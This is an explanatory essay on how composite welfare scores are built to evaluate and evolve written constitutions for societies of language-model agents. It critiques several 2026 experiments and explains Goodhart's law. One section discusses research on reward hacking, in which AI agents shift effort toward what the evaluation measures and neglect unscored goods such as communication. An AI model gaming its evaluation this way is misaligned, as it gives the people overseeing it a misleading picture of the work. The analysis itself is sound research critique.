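# Combining Several Welfare Metrics into One Objective for Societies of AI Agents

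## What it means to score a society of AI agents with one number

A composite score is a single number computed from several measurements. Researchers use such scores to compare groups of interacting AI agents and to search automatically for the rules under which a group does best. The best-known example outside AI is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries on a mix of health, education and income. Economists have argued about the index for decades, and much of what they say also applies to composite scores for AI agents.

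An agent society is several AI agents acting in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. The agents are usually language models. Each turn, a program describes the situation to the model in text, and the model replies with an action. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation called GovSim, in which the agents play fishermen who share one stock of fish. Every month, each agent privately decides how much to catch, and then they all talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to a ceiling of 100 units. The game ends after twelve months, or earlier if the stock falls below 5 units. A full stock recovers by the next month if the group catches at most half of it. If the group catches more, the next month's stock is smaller, and no single agent can prevent that by holding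 back.

A constitution is the written set of rules placed in every agent's instructions. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) gives each rule a short name, some guidance in ordinary language and a priority. When several rules apply, the agent follows the one with the highest priority. A norm is a regular pattern of behaviour in the society, whether or not a written rule requires it. Agents can ignore a rule, and they can fall into habits that no rule covers, so somebody has to run the society and measure its behaviour, which can't be predicted from the constitution alone.

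### Why a search needs a single number

A metric is a measured quantity, such as the share of agents still alive at the end or the number of fights. A person comparing two societies can look at all the metrics and conclude that each society does better on some of them, without deciding which is better overall.

An optimiser cannot leave it there. An optimiser is the procedure that proposes rules or policies, scores them and keeps the best, and keeping the best requires a verdict on every pair of candidates. Sometimes the metrics supply one without any further decision. If one outcome is at least as good as another on every metric and better on at least one, it dominates the other. But most interesting pairs are not like that. One constitution produces more and the other keeps more agents alive, neither dominates, and the search still has to put one of them ahead and carry on. (Some search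 methods keep a whole set of undominated candidates, but then somebody has to pick one from the set to deploy.)

Learning algorithms also need a single score. The appendix to *Large Legislative Models* (2024) describes a kind of economic simulation in which the policymaker is a learning agent whose reward at each time step is the change in social welfare since the previous step. This type of algorithm learns from one reward number at a time, so someone must define "social welfare" before training starts.

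### From metrics to a winner

Finding the constitution under which a society of AI agents scores highest takes six steps: choosing the metrics, normalising them, weighting them, combining them into one score, averaging that score over runs, and maximising the average. An invented example illustrates all six.

Eight agents run a village mill for fifty turns. They grow grain, grind it, eat, and can steal from one another, and an agent that runs out of food dies. Constitution A puts milling first, while Constitution B tells agents to feed hungry neighbours before they mill. The researcher chooses three metrics: sacks of flour, agents alive at the end, and thefts. Kumar and colleagues give good reasons not to rely on a single total like flour, though it would be simpler. Such a total doesn't account for deaths, distinguish cooperation from coercion, or penalise a society in which one agent does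 all the work.

Sacks of flour and thefts are measured in different units, so the researcher next normalises the metrics, which means rescaling them, usually to run from 0 to 1, so that they can be combined. This requires choosing goalposts, the values that count as 0 and as 1. For flour, these are no sacks and 200 sacks, and for survival, no survivors and all eight. The theft scale is reversed, so 40 thefts count as 0 and none as 1. The score is the weighted sum, with weights of 0.4 for flour, 0.4 for survival and 0.2 for the absence of theft. The researcher runs each constitution twice.

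| Run | Flour | Alive | Thefts | Normalised values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 160 sacks | 4 of 8 | 10 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A, second | 140 sacks | 6 of 8 | 14 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.71 |
| B, first | 100 sacks | 8 of 8 | 4 | 0.50, 1.00, 0.90 | 0.78 |
| B, second | 80 sacks | 6 of 8 | 8 | 0.40, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.62 |

For the first row, the sum is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.67. Constitution A averages 0.69 and B averages 0.70, so the optimiser keeps B.

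The averaging matters because language models choose their words partly at random, and the same constitution can give quite different runs. One constitution in the tests by Kumar and colleagues, which told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, scored anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35 over ten runs. What the optimiser is after is therefore the constitution with the highest expected score,

C* = arg max E[S(τ)],

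where τ is the record of one run, S(τ) is its score, E is the average over all the runs that a constitution might produce, and "arg max" picks out the constitution for which that average is largest. Nobody can compute the average exactly. Kumar and colleagues estimated it from two runs per constitution during the search and from ten for the results they reported. With one run each in the mill, either constitution could have won by luck.

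Apart from luck, the result in the mill example depends on every decision the researcher made. If 160 sacks rather than 200 count as a full score for flour, A wins by 0.765 to 0.745. If a tenth of the total weight moves from survival to flour, A wins by 0.70 to 0.66. A also wins if the researcher drops thefts and weights the other two metrics equally, or if the score of a run is its worst normalised value. These changes affect only the scoring, and the eight agents behave the same in every version. The numbers in this example are deliberately close, and a constitution that did better than its rival on every metric would win in all of them.

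The weights and goalposts together set a trade-off rate, which is how much of one metric makes up for losing one unit of another. In the mill, one more surviving agent adds 0.4 ÷ 8 = 0.05 to the score, and one more sack of flour adds 0.4 ÷ 200 = 0.002. One more surviving agent therefore adds as much as 25 sacks and, by the same arithmetic, offsets ten thefts. With the lower goalpost, an agent is worth 20 sacks, even though the weights are the same.

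Compensability is the extent to which a high value on one metric can make up for a low value on another. A weighted sum allows full compensation. A run in which the mill reaches 200 sacks, nobody steals and all eight agents are dead by the last turn scores 0.60, only 0.02 less than B's second run, in which six of the eight survived. If the researcher had multiplied the three values instead of adding them, the run with no survivors would have scored zero.

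### Social welfare functions

Economists have long studied a version of this problem. A social welfare function is a rule that turns the welfare levels of individuals into one value for the group. Abram Bergson introduced the idea in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed it in 1947. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives the usual formula, W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where x is a state of society and Uᵢ(x) is the welfare of individual i in that state.

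The formula leaves the shape of W open, so whoever uses it must supply the value judgement that W expresses. Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible", a line that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) quote in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated* when they explain why the function was useless for making policy decisions.

Three shapes come up again and again, and Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, trace each to its usual source. The sum of everyone's welfare is the utilitarian rule, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham. The minimum, which looks only at the worst-off individual, takes its inspiration from John Rawls. The product comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. Suppose three agents can end up in one of three ways:

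| Outcome | Welfare of the three agents | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9, 5, 1 | 15 | 1 | 45 |
| Second | 7, 5, 2 | 14 | 2 | 70 |
| Third | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 | 64 |

The first outcome has the highest sum, the second the highest product and the third the highest minimum. The sum doesn't depend on which agents have the welfare, and the minimum depends only on the lowest value. The product responds to proportional changes, so it rises from the first outcome to the second, which doubles the poorest agent's welfare and reduces the richest agent's by less than a quarter.

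These rules also have practical uses. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies all three to an electricity grid that cannot take all the power its small producers could feed in. Different producers lose out under each rule. The operator can minimise the total amount cut (the sum), minimise the largest cut to any one producer (the minimum rule, stated in terms of losses), or maximise the sum of the logarithms of the accepted amounts, which is equivalent to maximising their product.

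Which rule is defensible depends partly on comparability, meaning which comparisons of welfare between individuals, or of values between metrics, are treated as meaningful. The sum makes sense only if a unit of welfare for one agent matches a unit for another. The minimum requires only knowing who is worse off. The product gives the same ranking even if each agent's welfare is measured in a different unit, but it needs an agreed zero point for each agent. Some comparison is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, as it applies to welfare, to the lack of any comparison between individuals.

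All three rules respect the Pareto principle, at least where welfare is positive. Under this principle, an outcome that is better for every individual is better for the group. Some popular measures violate it. Hall and colleagues compare an outcome in which two agents bear costs of 1 and 2 with another in which both bear costs of 3. Both agents prefer the first. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is 1/6 for the first and 0 for the second, so an optimiser that minimised inequality alone would choose the outcome that is worse for both. The principle seldom settles a choice, however, because most policies help some people and hurt others.

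### Individuals and metrics

Most welfare theory is about social welfare functions, which combine the welfare of individuals. A composite score combines metrics such as flour, survivors and thefts, each of which already describes the whole society. The two are easy to confuse because the arithmetic looks identical.

In their appendix, Kumar and colleagues first define a social welfare function over the utilities of individual agents. They then define their Stability Score as 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict, with negative totals set to zero. This formula doesn't include any individual's utility. They describe the score as grounded in the Bergson–Samuelson framework, but the framework provides little grounding for it. The framework is about individuals, and because it allows a function of any shape, it gives no reason to choose these three weights over any others.

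They also say that one constitution "Pareto-dominates" another when it scores higher and none of the three metrics is worse. This is dominance across metrics, which does not imply that every agent is at least as well off, as the Pareto principle requires. In the mill example, two runs could each end with six survivors, with more flour and fewer thefts in the second. The second run would dominate even if an agent that survived the first run starved in the second and another lived in its place. The survival rate would be the same, but one agent would be worse off and another better off, so the Pareto principle would not rank the two runs. The composite also doesn't resolve the complaint about one agent doing all the work, since productivity is still a total for the society.

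A composite score can still reflect how individual agents fare if one of its metrics does. *The AI Economist* (2020), which uses machine learning to design tax schedules in a simulated economy, multiplies productivity by equality, and equality depends on how income is spread across the agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar product, total income × (1 − inequality index). If one derives the index from a social welfare function in the right way, this product ranks societies exactly as that function does.

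Other scores in current use are further from individual welfare. Shen and colleagues score the fishing game with a weighted mean of five normalised metrics. Survival time, survival rate and restraint in harvesting get a quarter of the weight each, and total catch and equality get an eighth each, because, they argue, the first three bear directly on sustainability. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, multiply cooperation by autonomy, integrity and fairness. The regime with the most cooperation had the lowest product of the three they tested. Kumar and colleagues wrote the Stability Score for a grid world, and Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, kept its weights and also applied it to a public goods game and a trading market.

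## Two experiments that evolved rules for AI agents against one score

### A grid world with an Overseer

The grid world of Kumar and colleagues is six squares by six, with six agents that all run on the same language model. Three are building a shelter, which takes 150 units of wood, and the other three are building a market, which takes 120 units of stone and 30 gems. A game lasts 40 turns. An agent sees only its own square and the squares around it, and each turn it takes one action: move, gather a resource, deposit it in the team's project, give it away, send a message, or rest. It can also attack another agent, which kills the target one time in four, or try to steal, which works two times in five.

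Every ten turns a part of the program called the Overseer removes the agent that has deposited the least so far. The agents can't prevent these removals, and four of the six are gone by the end, so the survival rate can never exceed a third. Because the Overseer ranks agents against each other, an agent can save itself either by depositing more or by making another agent deposit less. Sabotage is therefore rational, and Kumar and colleagues were looking for rules under which the agents would do the work anyway.

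Kumar and colleagues call a game successful if both projects are complete and each team still has a living member. The search instead uses the Stability Score, in which productivity is the average completion of the two projects and conflict counts attacks and thefts. They give productivity the largest weight, 0.5, on the utilitarian ground that collective output comes first. Survival gets 0.3 out of a Rawlsian concern for the worst-off, whom they identify with the agents that the Overseer removes. Conflict lowers the score with a weight of 0.2, which they base on the harm principle, the idea that a society may restrain its members from hurting others.

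These reasons support including the three metrics in the score, and perhaps ranking them in that order, but they don't justify a weight of 0.3 over 0.25 or 0.4. The Rawlsian reason has a further problem in this world, because the Overseer takes four agents whatever the constitution is. The weight on survival can reward a society for avoiding additional deaths, but it can't help those four, the agents it is supposed to protect. The highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, for a society that finishes both projects without conflict and keeps the two survivors the Overseer allows.

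### How the search works

The search starts from a deliberately bad constitution, which Kumar and colleagues call Zero-Sum. Its three rules are to sabotage the other team, hoard resources, and put your own survival first. In each round, a program picks an existing constitution and has OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B rewrite it. The same language model plays all six agents. The rewriting prompt contains the current rules and their Stability Score, productivity and conflict rate. It also includes hints to check whether the rules are specific enough, whether their order of priority is right, and whether the agents are wasting turns. The program then runs two games under the new constitution and averages the scores.

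Three populations of ten constitutions evolve side by side. Every five rounds, the best fifth of each population moves to the next one, which spreads good rules without making the populations all alike at once. The program usually picks a high-scoring constitution to rewrite, but one time in ten it picks at random. It also keeps the best constitution of each length to preserve some variety. Thirty rounds produce about 90 new constitutions and 180 games, and cost $50 to $100 in computing fees.

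The best score rose in jumps. It was 0.104 after the first round, 0.254 by the eleventh and 0.517 by the eighteenth. In round 23 it reached 0.577, when the model wrote a rule that any agent carrying something its team needs must deposit it immediately. No later candidate did better. The winning constitution has seven rules:

| Priority | Rule | What agents should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deposit First | Deposit a needed resource at once, without moving or gathering that turn |
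| 2 | Survival Focus | Keep depositing, to stay above the teammate with the fewest deposits |
| 3 | Gather & Deposit | When carrying nothing useful, gather a needed resource from the current square |
| 4 | Dynamic Targeting | Head for the resource that the team is furthest short of |
| 5 | Share Resources | Give any surplus to teammates nearby |
| 6 | Report Rich Cluster | Broadcast only after finding two or more needed units on a square |
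| 7 | Conflict Avoidance | Attack or steal only in reply to an attack in the same turn |

The second rule can't work for every agent, because one of them always has the fewest deposits. It makes agents who fear the Overseer compete to deposit more, and the productivity metric measures deposits.

Kumar and colleagues write that the search found these rules without explicit guidance toward cooperation. The starting constitution contained no such guidance, but the model that rewrote the rules received the conflict rate with the score every time. The full text of the seventh rule even ends with the remark that less conflict "protects score", which refers to the optimiser's objective and means little to an agent trying to build a shelter.

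### The four constitutions compared

Kumar and colleagues then compared the evolved constitution with three others over ten games each: Zero-Sum, one written by Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 Opus, and the one mentioned earlier that asks agents to be helpful, harmless and honest.

| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Sum | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
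| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution scores 0.556, which is 123 per cent higher than the 0.249 for the one based on general principles and 67 per cent higher than Claude's. Survival is the same in all three because none of these societies lost anyone beyond the Overseer's four. The gap between 0.249 and 0.556 therefore comes entirely from productivity, and much of it from agents using their turns to work instead of sending messages. Under Zero-Sum, the agents killed one another and the weighted sum came to about −0.07, which the formula turns into zero.

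The gaps are far larger than the variation from game to game. Scores under the evolved constitution had a standard deviation of only 0.008. The ten games do include the two that the search itself had played, and a constitution that wins on two games has probably been a little lucky in them. If those two averaged 0.577, the other eight averaged about 0.55, so the luck was small. (Something is off in the reporting, though. The highest single score given for this constitution is 0.570, and two games can't average more than the higher of them.)

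Luck in the search matters more. Kumar and colleagues report five searches. The three that used a single population reached best scores of 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, and the two that used three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530. They credit the extra populations with keeping the search out of dead ends, such as one in which agents broadcast messages every turn. They may be right, but five searches are weak evidence, and one single-population search (0.536) scored slightly higher than one three-population search (0.530). Replaying the winning constitution ten times measures how much its score varies, but not how often a new search would find one as good.

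The productivity figure is hard to reconcile with the game's rules as Kumar and colleagues print them. An agent takes one action per turn and gathers one unit per action. With six agents for the first ten turns, then five, four and three, a society has 180 actions per game, including moves and deposits. The two projects together need 300 units, but the reported average of 15 gathers per agent would supply only about 92. Either one action moves several units or some of the printed numbers are wrong. The ranking probably still holds, since all four constitutions presumably ran in the same program. But the result rests on productivity alone, and a reader can't work out from the description what a productivity of 91 per cent means.

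### What Claude knew

Kumar and colleagues use the constitution Claude wrote to argue that even a capable model can't write good rules in a single attempt. They describe it in their abstract as written "with explicit knowledge of the objective", and repeat that description in their appendix, just below the prompt they used.

The prompt doesn't support this. It covers the board, the teams, what each project needs, every action with its odds of success, and the Overseer. It omits the Stability Score, the weights, and any hint that attacks lower a society's score. Instead of an objective, Claude was told that there is no explicit winner and that the projects may or may not be completed, so it had to guess what its rules were for. It reasonably guessed that agents should earn survival by depositing, cooperate, avoid needless harm, compete through hard work, and adapt as the Overseer's next review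 approaches. The rule on cooperation encouraged agents to share information by message. An author who knew that half the score was productivity, and that every message used up a turn, might well have left that out.

The comparison was uneven in other ways too. Claude was limited to four to six rules, while the evolved constitution has seven. Claude read that an agent carries one resource at a time, but according to the appendix, agents have unlimited carrying capacity. Claude also wrote one constitution without seeing any games, while the search tried about 90 and got a score for each. So the gap between 0.332 and 0.556 combines the effects of knowing the objective, seeing results and having many attempts, and the experiment can't separate them. A fairer test would give Claude the formula and keep the best of 90 attempts, or let it revise its rules after each game.

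The experiment supports the narrower claim that GPT-OSS-120B, with measured results to learn from, produced better rules than a stronger model that had no results and no stated goal. In their lay summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kumar and colleagues accurately describe Claude's constitution only as the work of a state-of-the-art AI in a single attempt.

The "human-designed" constitution deserves similar caution. Its three principles come from work on making a single assistant behave well, and nobody appears to have tuned them to this game. The search beat it by 123 per cent, but that is weak evidence of how the search would compare with a person who had read the formula and spent a few hours on the problem. Kumar and colleagues attribute the constitution's poor result partly to its rules having no order of priority, but the version in their appendix numbers the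 priorities from one to three.

### Letting the agents vote on the rules

Niranjani and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the first study, compared constitutions evolved by an outside optimiser with ones the agents wrote themselves. They used three environments, each with six agents in two teams and an Overseer that removes one agent every ten turns.

The grid world is much like the first one, but a game lasts 80 turns, and an agent can send a message and act physically in the same turn. In the public goods game, which lasts 40 turns, each player receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the living players. If all six contribute everything, each gets 15 tokens. If one keeps its ten tokens and the rest contribute all of theirs, that player ends the round with 22.5 and the others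 with 12.5. An individual always gains by holding tokens back, but the group does best when everyone contributes everything. The trading game also lasts 40 turns. Each agent starts with some goods and a private list of goods it needs, which it can get only by trading with one other agent at a time.

In every environment, some societies had no constitution, some voted on their own rules, and some followed an evolved constitution from the start. The voting societies began with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and a simple majority adopted them. Niranjani and colleagues call this deliberation, though they had switched off the debating stage, so the agents went straight from proposing to voting. Each combination of environment and method ran with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a game. The mean Stability Scores were:

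| Environment | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules | Evolved against voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 | p < 0.001 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 | p < 0.001 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 | p = 0.47 |

The p-values come from Welch's t-test, which estimates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed between two groups whose scores may vary by different amounts. The worst run under evolved rules scored higher than the best run under voted rules in both the grid world (0.438 to 0.433) and the public goods game (0.460 to 0.419). Voted rules did better than no rules in the public goods game (p = 0.004), though that result would not be significant after a strict correction for the 18 tests that Niranjani and colleagues ran. In the grid world, the improvement over no rules could easily be luck (p = 0.18).

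Some of the evolved rules' lead may come from the set-up. The description suggests that the votes took place at the end of each ten-turn period. If so, the voting societies played their first ten turns, when the most agents are alive, without rules. Niranjani and colleagues also describe each evolved constitution as the one with the highest mean over the same ten seeds used for the comparison, but they don't say how many they chose from. They did not select the voted constitutions this way, and each run used a new one.

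The grid-world constitution has the same seven rules as the earlier one, under the same names and in almost the same words, although Niranjani and colleagues say that their search began from a blank page. This part is better read as a second test of the earlier constitution in a longer game. Productivity was again about 92 per cent. The score fell from 0.556 to 0.458 because six agents cannot survive a removal every ten turns for 80 turns. In the results for individual runs, every grid-world society has a survival rate of zero, whatever its rules. The society with the best score in that environment, 0.500, finished both projects but had no living members at the end.

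No method beat any other in the trading game. Niranjani and colleagues argue that no general rule could help much there, because whether a trade is good depends on what the other party privately wants, and the model already reasons about that case by case. The evolved trading rules are accordingly vague, such as accepting a trade that brings in something useful and otherwise considering a refusal. The explanation is plausible, but ten runs per method can't establish that rules make no difference. Based on the reported test statistic, the data are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 0.07 for the evolved rules to a disadvantage of about 0.03. An advantage of 0.07 would be about three-quarters of the advantage in the public goods game, which reversed when Niranjani and colleagues made contributing less worthwhile.

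### Why only the optimiser wrote a punishment rule

Players in the public goods game can punish each other, spending one token to take three from the target. In laboratory experiments with people, such costly punishment keeps contributions up, and Niranjani and colleagues regard it as the standard remedy for free-riding. The evolved constitution for the game requires players to contribute all ten tokens every round, spend one token punishing a player who contributed less in the previous round, and announce their intention to contribute. Niranjani and colleagues report that no agent proposed a punishment rule in 30 voting runs. They conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to pass sanctions against its own members, and that this reluctance does not constrain an outside optimiser.

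The voting agents appear willing to pass sanctions. In 29 of the 30 runs, the final constitution included a penalty, such as a 5 per cent cut in the resources of an agent that had contributed too little. These constitutions lack a rule under which one agent gives up some of its own resources to punish another. The agents wrote as though a government would collect the fines, and in one grid-world constitution they assigned the job to the Overseer, but no part of the program collected them. A penalty took effect only if the agents chose to carry it out, and often they had no action available for doing so.

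Incentives explain part of the difference. Punishment benefits the whole group but uses only the punisher's tokens, so each agent would rather leave it to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of language models in public goods games, calls this a second-order dilemma. The Overseer makes the dilemma worse because it removes the poorest player, and a player who spends a token on punishment falls behind everyone except the target. An agent that proposes a punishment rule therefore accepts a greater risk of being removed. The optimiser uses only the group's score and has no tokens of its own to spend.

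The two kinds of rule-writer also had different information. The prompt for the evolutionary search lists the punishment action and its price, works through the free-rider example, identifies full contribution as the best outcome for the group, and gives the complete formula for the score. A model that knows any experimental economics would almost certainly take this as a hint to use punishment. Agents had read about punishment in their instructions for playing the game, but the prompt in which they propose amendments doesn't mention it. That prompt contains the current rules, a summary of results, and general questions about why agents are being eliminated and what is missing.

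The figure of 30 runs also overstates the evidence, because only the ten public goods runs had a punishment action. Agents in the grid world could have threatened to attack free-riders, but traders had nothing comparable. The tally behind the claim comes from a keyword search of the rules that agents adopted, so it would miss a punishment rule that one agent proposed and the others voted down.

That distinction mattered a great deal in a different experiment. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), groups of five agents shared a fishery like the one in GovSim and wrote their laws as short computer programs. These programs actually ran, and they could set catch limits, move money or expel a member. About 17 per cent of 2,171 proposals would have expelled a member identified in the ballot's preview. Voters passed 1.6 per cent of those,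 compared with 35 per cent of proposed catch limits. Expelling a member so that the fish will feed the rest isn't the same as punishing a free-rider, but it is at least as harsh, and these agents readily proposed it once the format allowed it.

The form of the ballot also had a large effect. Rehm varied only when an expulsion law would take effect. Voters approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named an immediate victim, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. If the form of a ballot can change approval that much, the absence of a punishment rule in ten public goods runs may have more to do with how Niranjani and colleagues set up the vote than with self-government itself.

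It is also unclear whether punishment raised the evolved society's score. Niranjani and colleagues think the gap in punishment explains much of the gap in performance. But they report no spending on punishment in any of the ten evolved runs, and productivity between 0.72 and 0.75, where 0.75 appears to be the maximum in this game. Productivity is average wealth divided by what a full contributor would earn over all 40 rounds, and the Overseer cuts some players' earnings short. The six players live for 10, 20, 30, 40, 40 and 40 rounds, which is 180 of a possible 240, or three-quarters.

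So the agents contributed nearly everything in nearly every round, and there was almost nobody to punish. The threat of punishment may have kept them contributing, or they may have obeyed the first rule and never needed the punishment rule. Running the same constitution without the punishment rule would show which, but Niranjani and colleagues don't report doing that. Evidence from people is only a rough guide. In the usual experiment, people's contributions shrink from round to round, and punishment stops the decline. But Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that contributions from a family of small language models stayed flat or rose.

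### Later work and the limits of both experiments

GPT-OSS-120B played every agent in both experiments, rewrote the constitutions, and cast all the votes. Newer models far surpass it, and nobody knows whether they would need a rule against chatting while carrying wood. Results of this kind vary between models. When fish were plentiful in Rehm's experiment, making their own laws helped agents from five of eight models and hurt agents from one. The two GPT-OSS-120B experiments also used groups of only six agents, and no outside researchers appear to have repeated either.

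The closest thing to a further test comes from the original team. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that the first study compared the evolved constitution only with fixed alternatives in a single environment. They gave the seven rules to three agents on a larger board without an Overseer, and used the search to evolve rules for three opponents, with the difference between the two sides' scores as its target. The agents with the seven rules stayed ahead in all 30 rounds, with an average lead of 0.27 and a smallest lead of 0.08.

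The same study gives a reason to doubt that this result shows robustness. A hand-written program of 20 lines, which walks to the nearest opponent and attacks, killed all three agents by the eighth turn. The search had failed to find a strategy that a programmer could write in a few minutes, so the seven rules had been tested only against weak opponents. Kumar, Singh and colleagues claim only that this much searching didn't break the constitution.

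Their most useful result for anyone running such a search is that it can lose a strong candidate if it plays too few games per candidate. When they rewarded the opponents only for lowering the other side's score and played two games per candidate, the search found a strong attacker by round 5, but the attacker's result fell from 0.87 to 0.51 by round 30, on a scale where 1 means that the other side scores nothing. With five games per candidate, the attackers stayed strong and finished at 0.83. Kumar, Singh and colleagues recommend at least five games per candidate for searches of that kind. The search that produced the seven rules used two, and Niranjani and colleagues used one.

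## Choosing what to measure, and what happens to the rest

The Stability Score measures only productivity, survival and conflict. How well the agents keep one another informed, how they divide the work and how people outside the society fare can all change without affecting the score. If a search finds rules that raise productivity at the expense of any of these, it will keep them.

The general warning is Goodhart's law. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Neither version helps predict which measures will fail or how badly.

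### A fixed budget and an incomplete score

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned the warning into a mathematical model and proved theorems about it, and a lot of later work builds on the same idea. In the model, the world has several attributes, and a person is better off with more of any of them. A budget limits the total, so once it is used up, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person defines a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and a machine keeps changing the world to raise that score.

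Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed budget on an attribute that counts toward the score. The score would rise, so the process could not have settled. The argument holds even if the omitted attribute matters greatly to the person and the score gains very little.

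Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the budget requires their squares to add up to no more than 100. The designers score only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. If the site starts out with plenty of diversity and well-being, the numbers might run like this:

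| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value. A designer who checked only the first half would therefore conclude that the score worked.

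### When leaving something out does harm

The first theorem doesn't show that anyone is worse off. For example, suppose utility is 3x + y and the budget is x + y ≤ 10. The best plan is to spend the whole budget on x, and maximizing a score that measures only x gives the same plan.

Shifting budget from neglected attributes to measured ones causes harm only if the trade gets worse as it continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from spending one more unit of budget on it. Their main sufficient condition for harm is that sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. On the website, the sensitivity of revenue falls from 0.25 when revenue is 2 to 0.07 when revenue is 7.1, while the sensitivity of the neglected attributes rises.

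Their second theorem gives the exact condition. If no attribute can grow or shrink without limit among the affordable states that reach a given level of utility, then maximising any incomplete score will eventually push utility below that level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Omitting an attribute can cause unlimited damage only if that attribute can fall without limit. In the website example, values below zero use up budget again because of the squares, so zero acts as a floor and the damage stops at 14.1.

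Two of the model's other assumptions fit agent societies poorly. It assumes the optimiser runs until nothing more can be gained, but the grid-world search stopped after 30 rounds. It also assumes the budget is fully used, and its trade-offs apply only then. A society whose agents waste half their turns can become more productive without giving up anything of value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use the model to show that a score limited to a few attributes should cover those with the highest current sensitivity. Small gains in the score are then real gains, as long as the optimiser doesn't waste resources. The website's designers chose correctly at the start, because revenue and quality were scarce. Their choice stopped being right at the midway point, when all four attributes were equally scarce, and they should have changed the score by then.

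### Partial neglect and measurement error

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach the milder conclusion that an AI agent puts less effort than it should into the aspects of quality its evaluation leaves out, though usually still some. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. In the adapted model, the agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality. Its behaviour depends partly on what its designer values and partly on the evaluation, which covers only some of those aspects.

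Suppose two aspects matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, and the agent gives equal weight to the true goal and to an evaluation that covers only one aspect. It will split its effort 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50, and total value falls by about 5 per cent. If the agent cares only about the evaluation, it puts no effort into the second aspect and the loss is 29 per cent.

Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should deny their axioms. Their result also requires the evaluation to have some influence separate from the true goal, and a critic could dispute how strong that influence is. In a search for constitutions it is strong, because the program selects on the score alone. But the language model that writes the candidates has tendencies from its training, which may protect some things that nobody scored.

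Metrics included in the score can mislead too. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the gap between a goal and its proxy as random error, and examines how the goal's value changes as candidates' scores rise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses a similar set-up and finds that this depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the goal. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, because the top-scoring candidates are increasingly those with the largest errors. A search that tries 90 constitutions and plays one or two games with each runs this risk even if its metrics are well chosen.

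### The agents that stopped talking

The clearest candidate for a neglected attribute in the grid world is communication. Kumar and colleagues sorted the agents' actions into types:

| Constitution | Productive | Social | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 24.8% | 62.2% | 13.0% |
| Written by Claude | 36.7% | 54.7% | 7.8% |
| Evolved | 84.1% | 0.9% | 15.0% |

Social actions fell from 62.2 per cent to 0.9 per cent. (A breakdown by turn in the paper's appendix puts the first figure between 42 and 45 per cent, which can't be reconciled with 62.2, but the drop is large either way.) Each message used up one of a limited number of turns, and messages weren't scored. They fell almost to their minimum, as the first theorem would predict.

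Kumar and colleagues argue that the search removed wasteful messages. Under the general principles, agents announced that they were heading north, asked where the wood was, and broadcast their plans while holding wood they could have deposited. Agents that all follow the same ordered rules can predict one another, so they have less need to talk. In one full game under the evolved rules, agents sent only three messages, all reporting a rich stone deposit on the same square.

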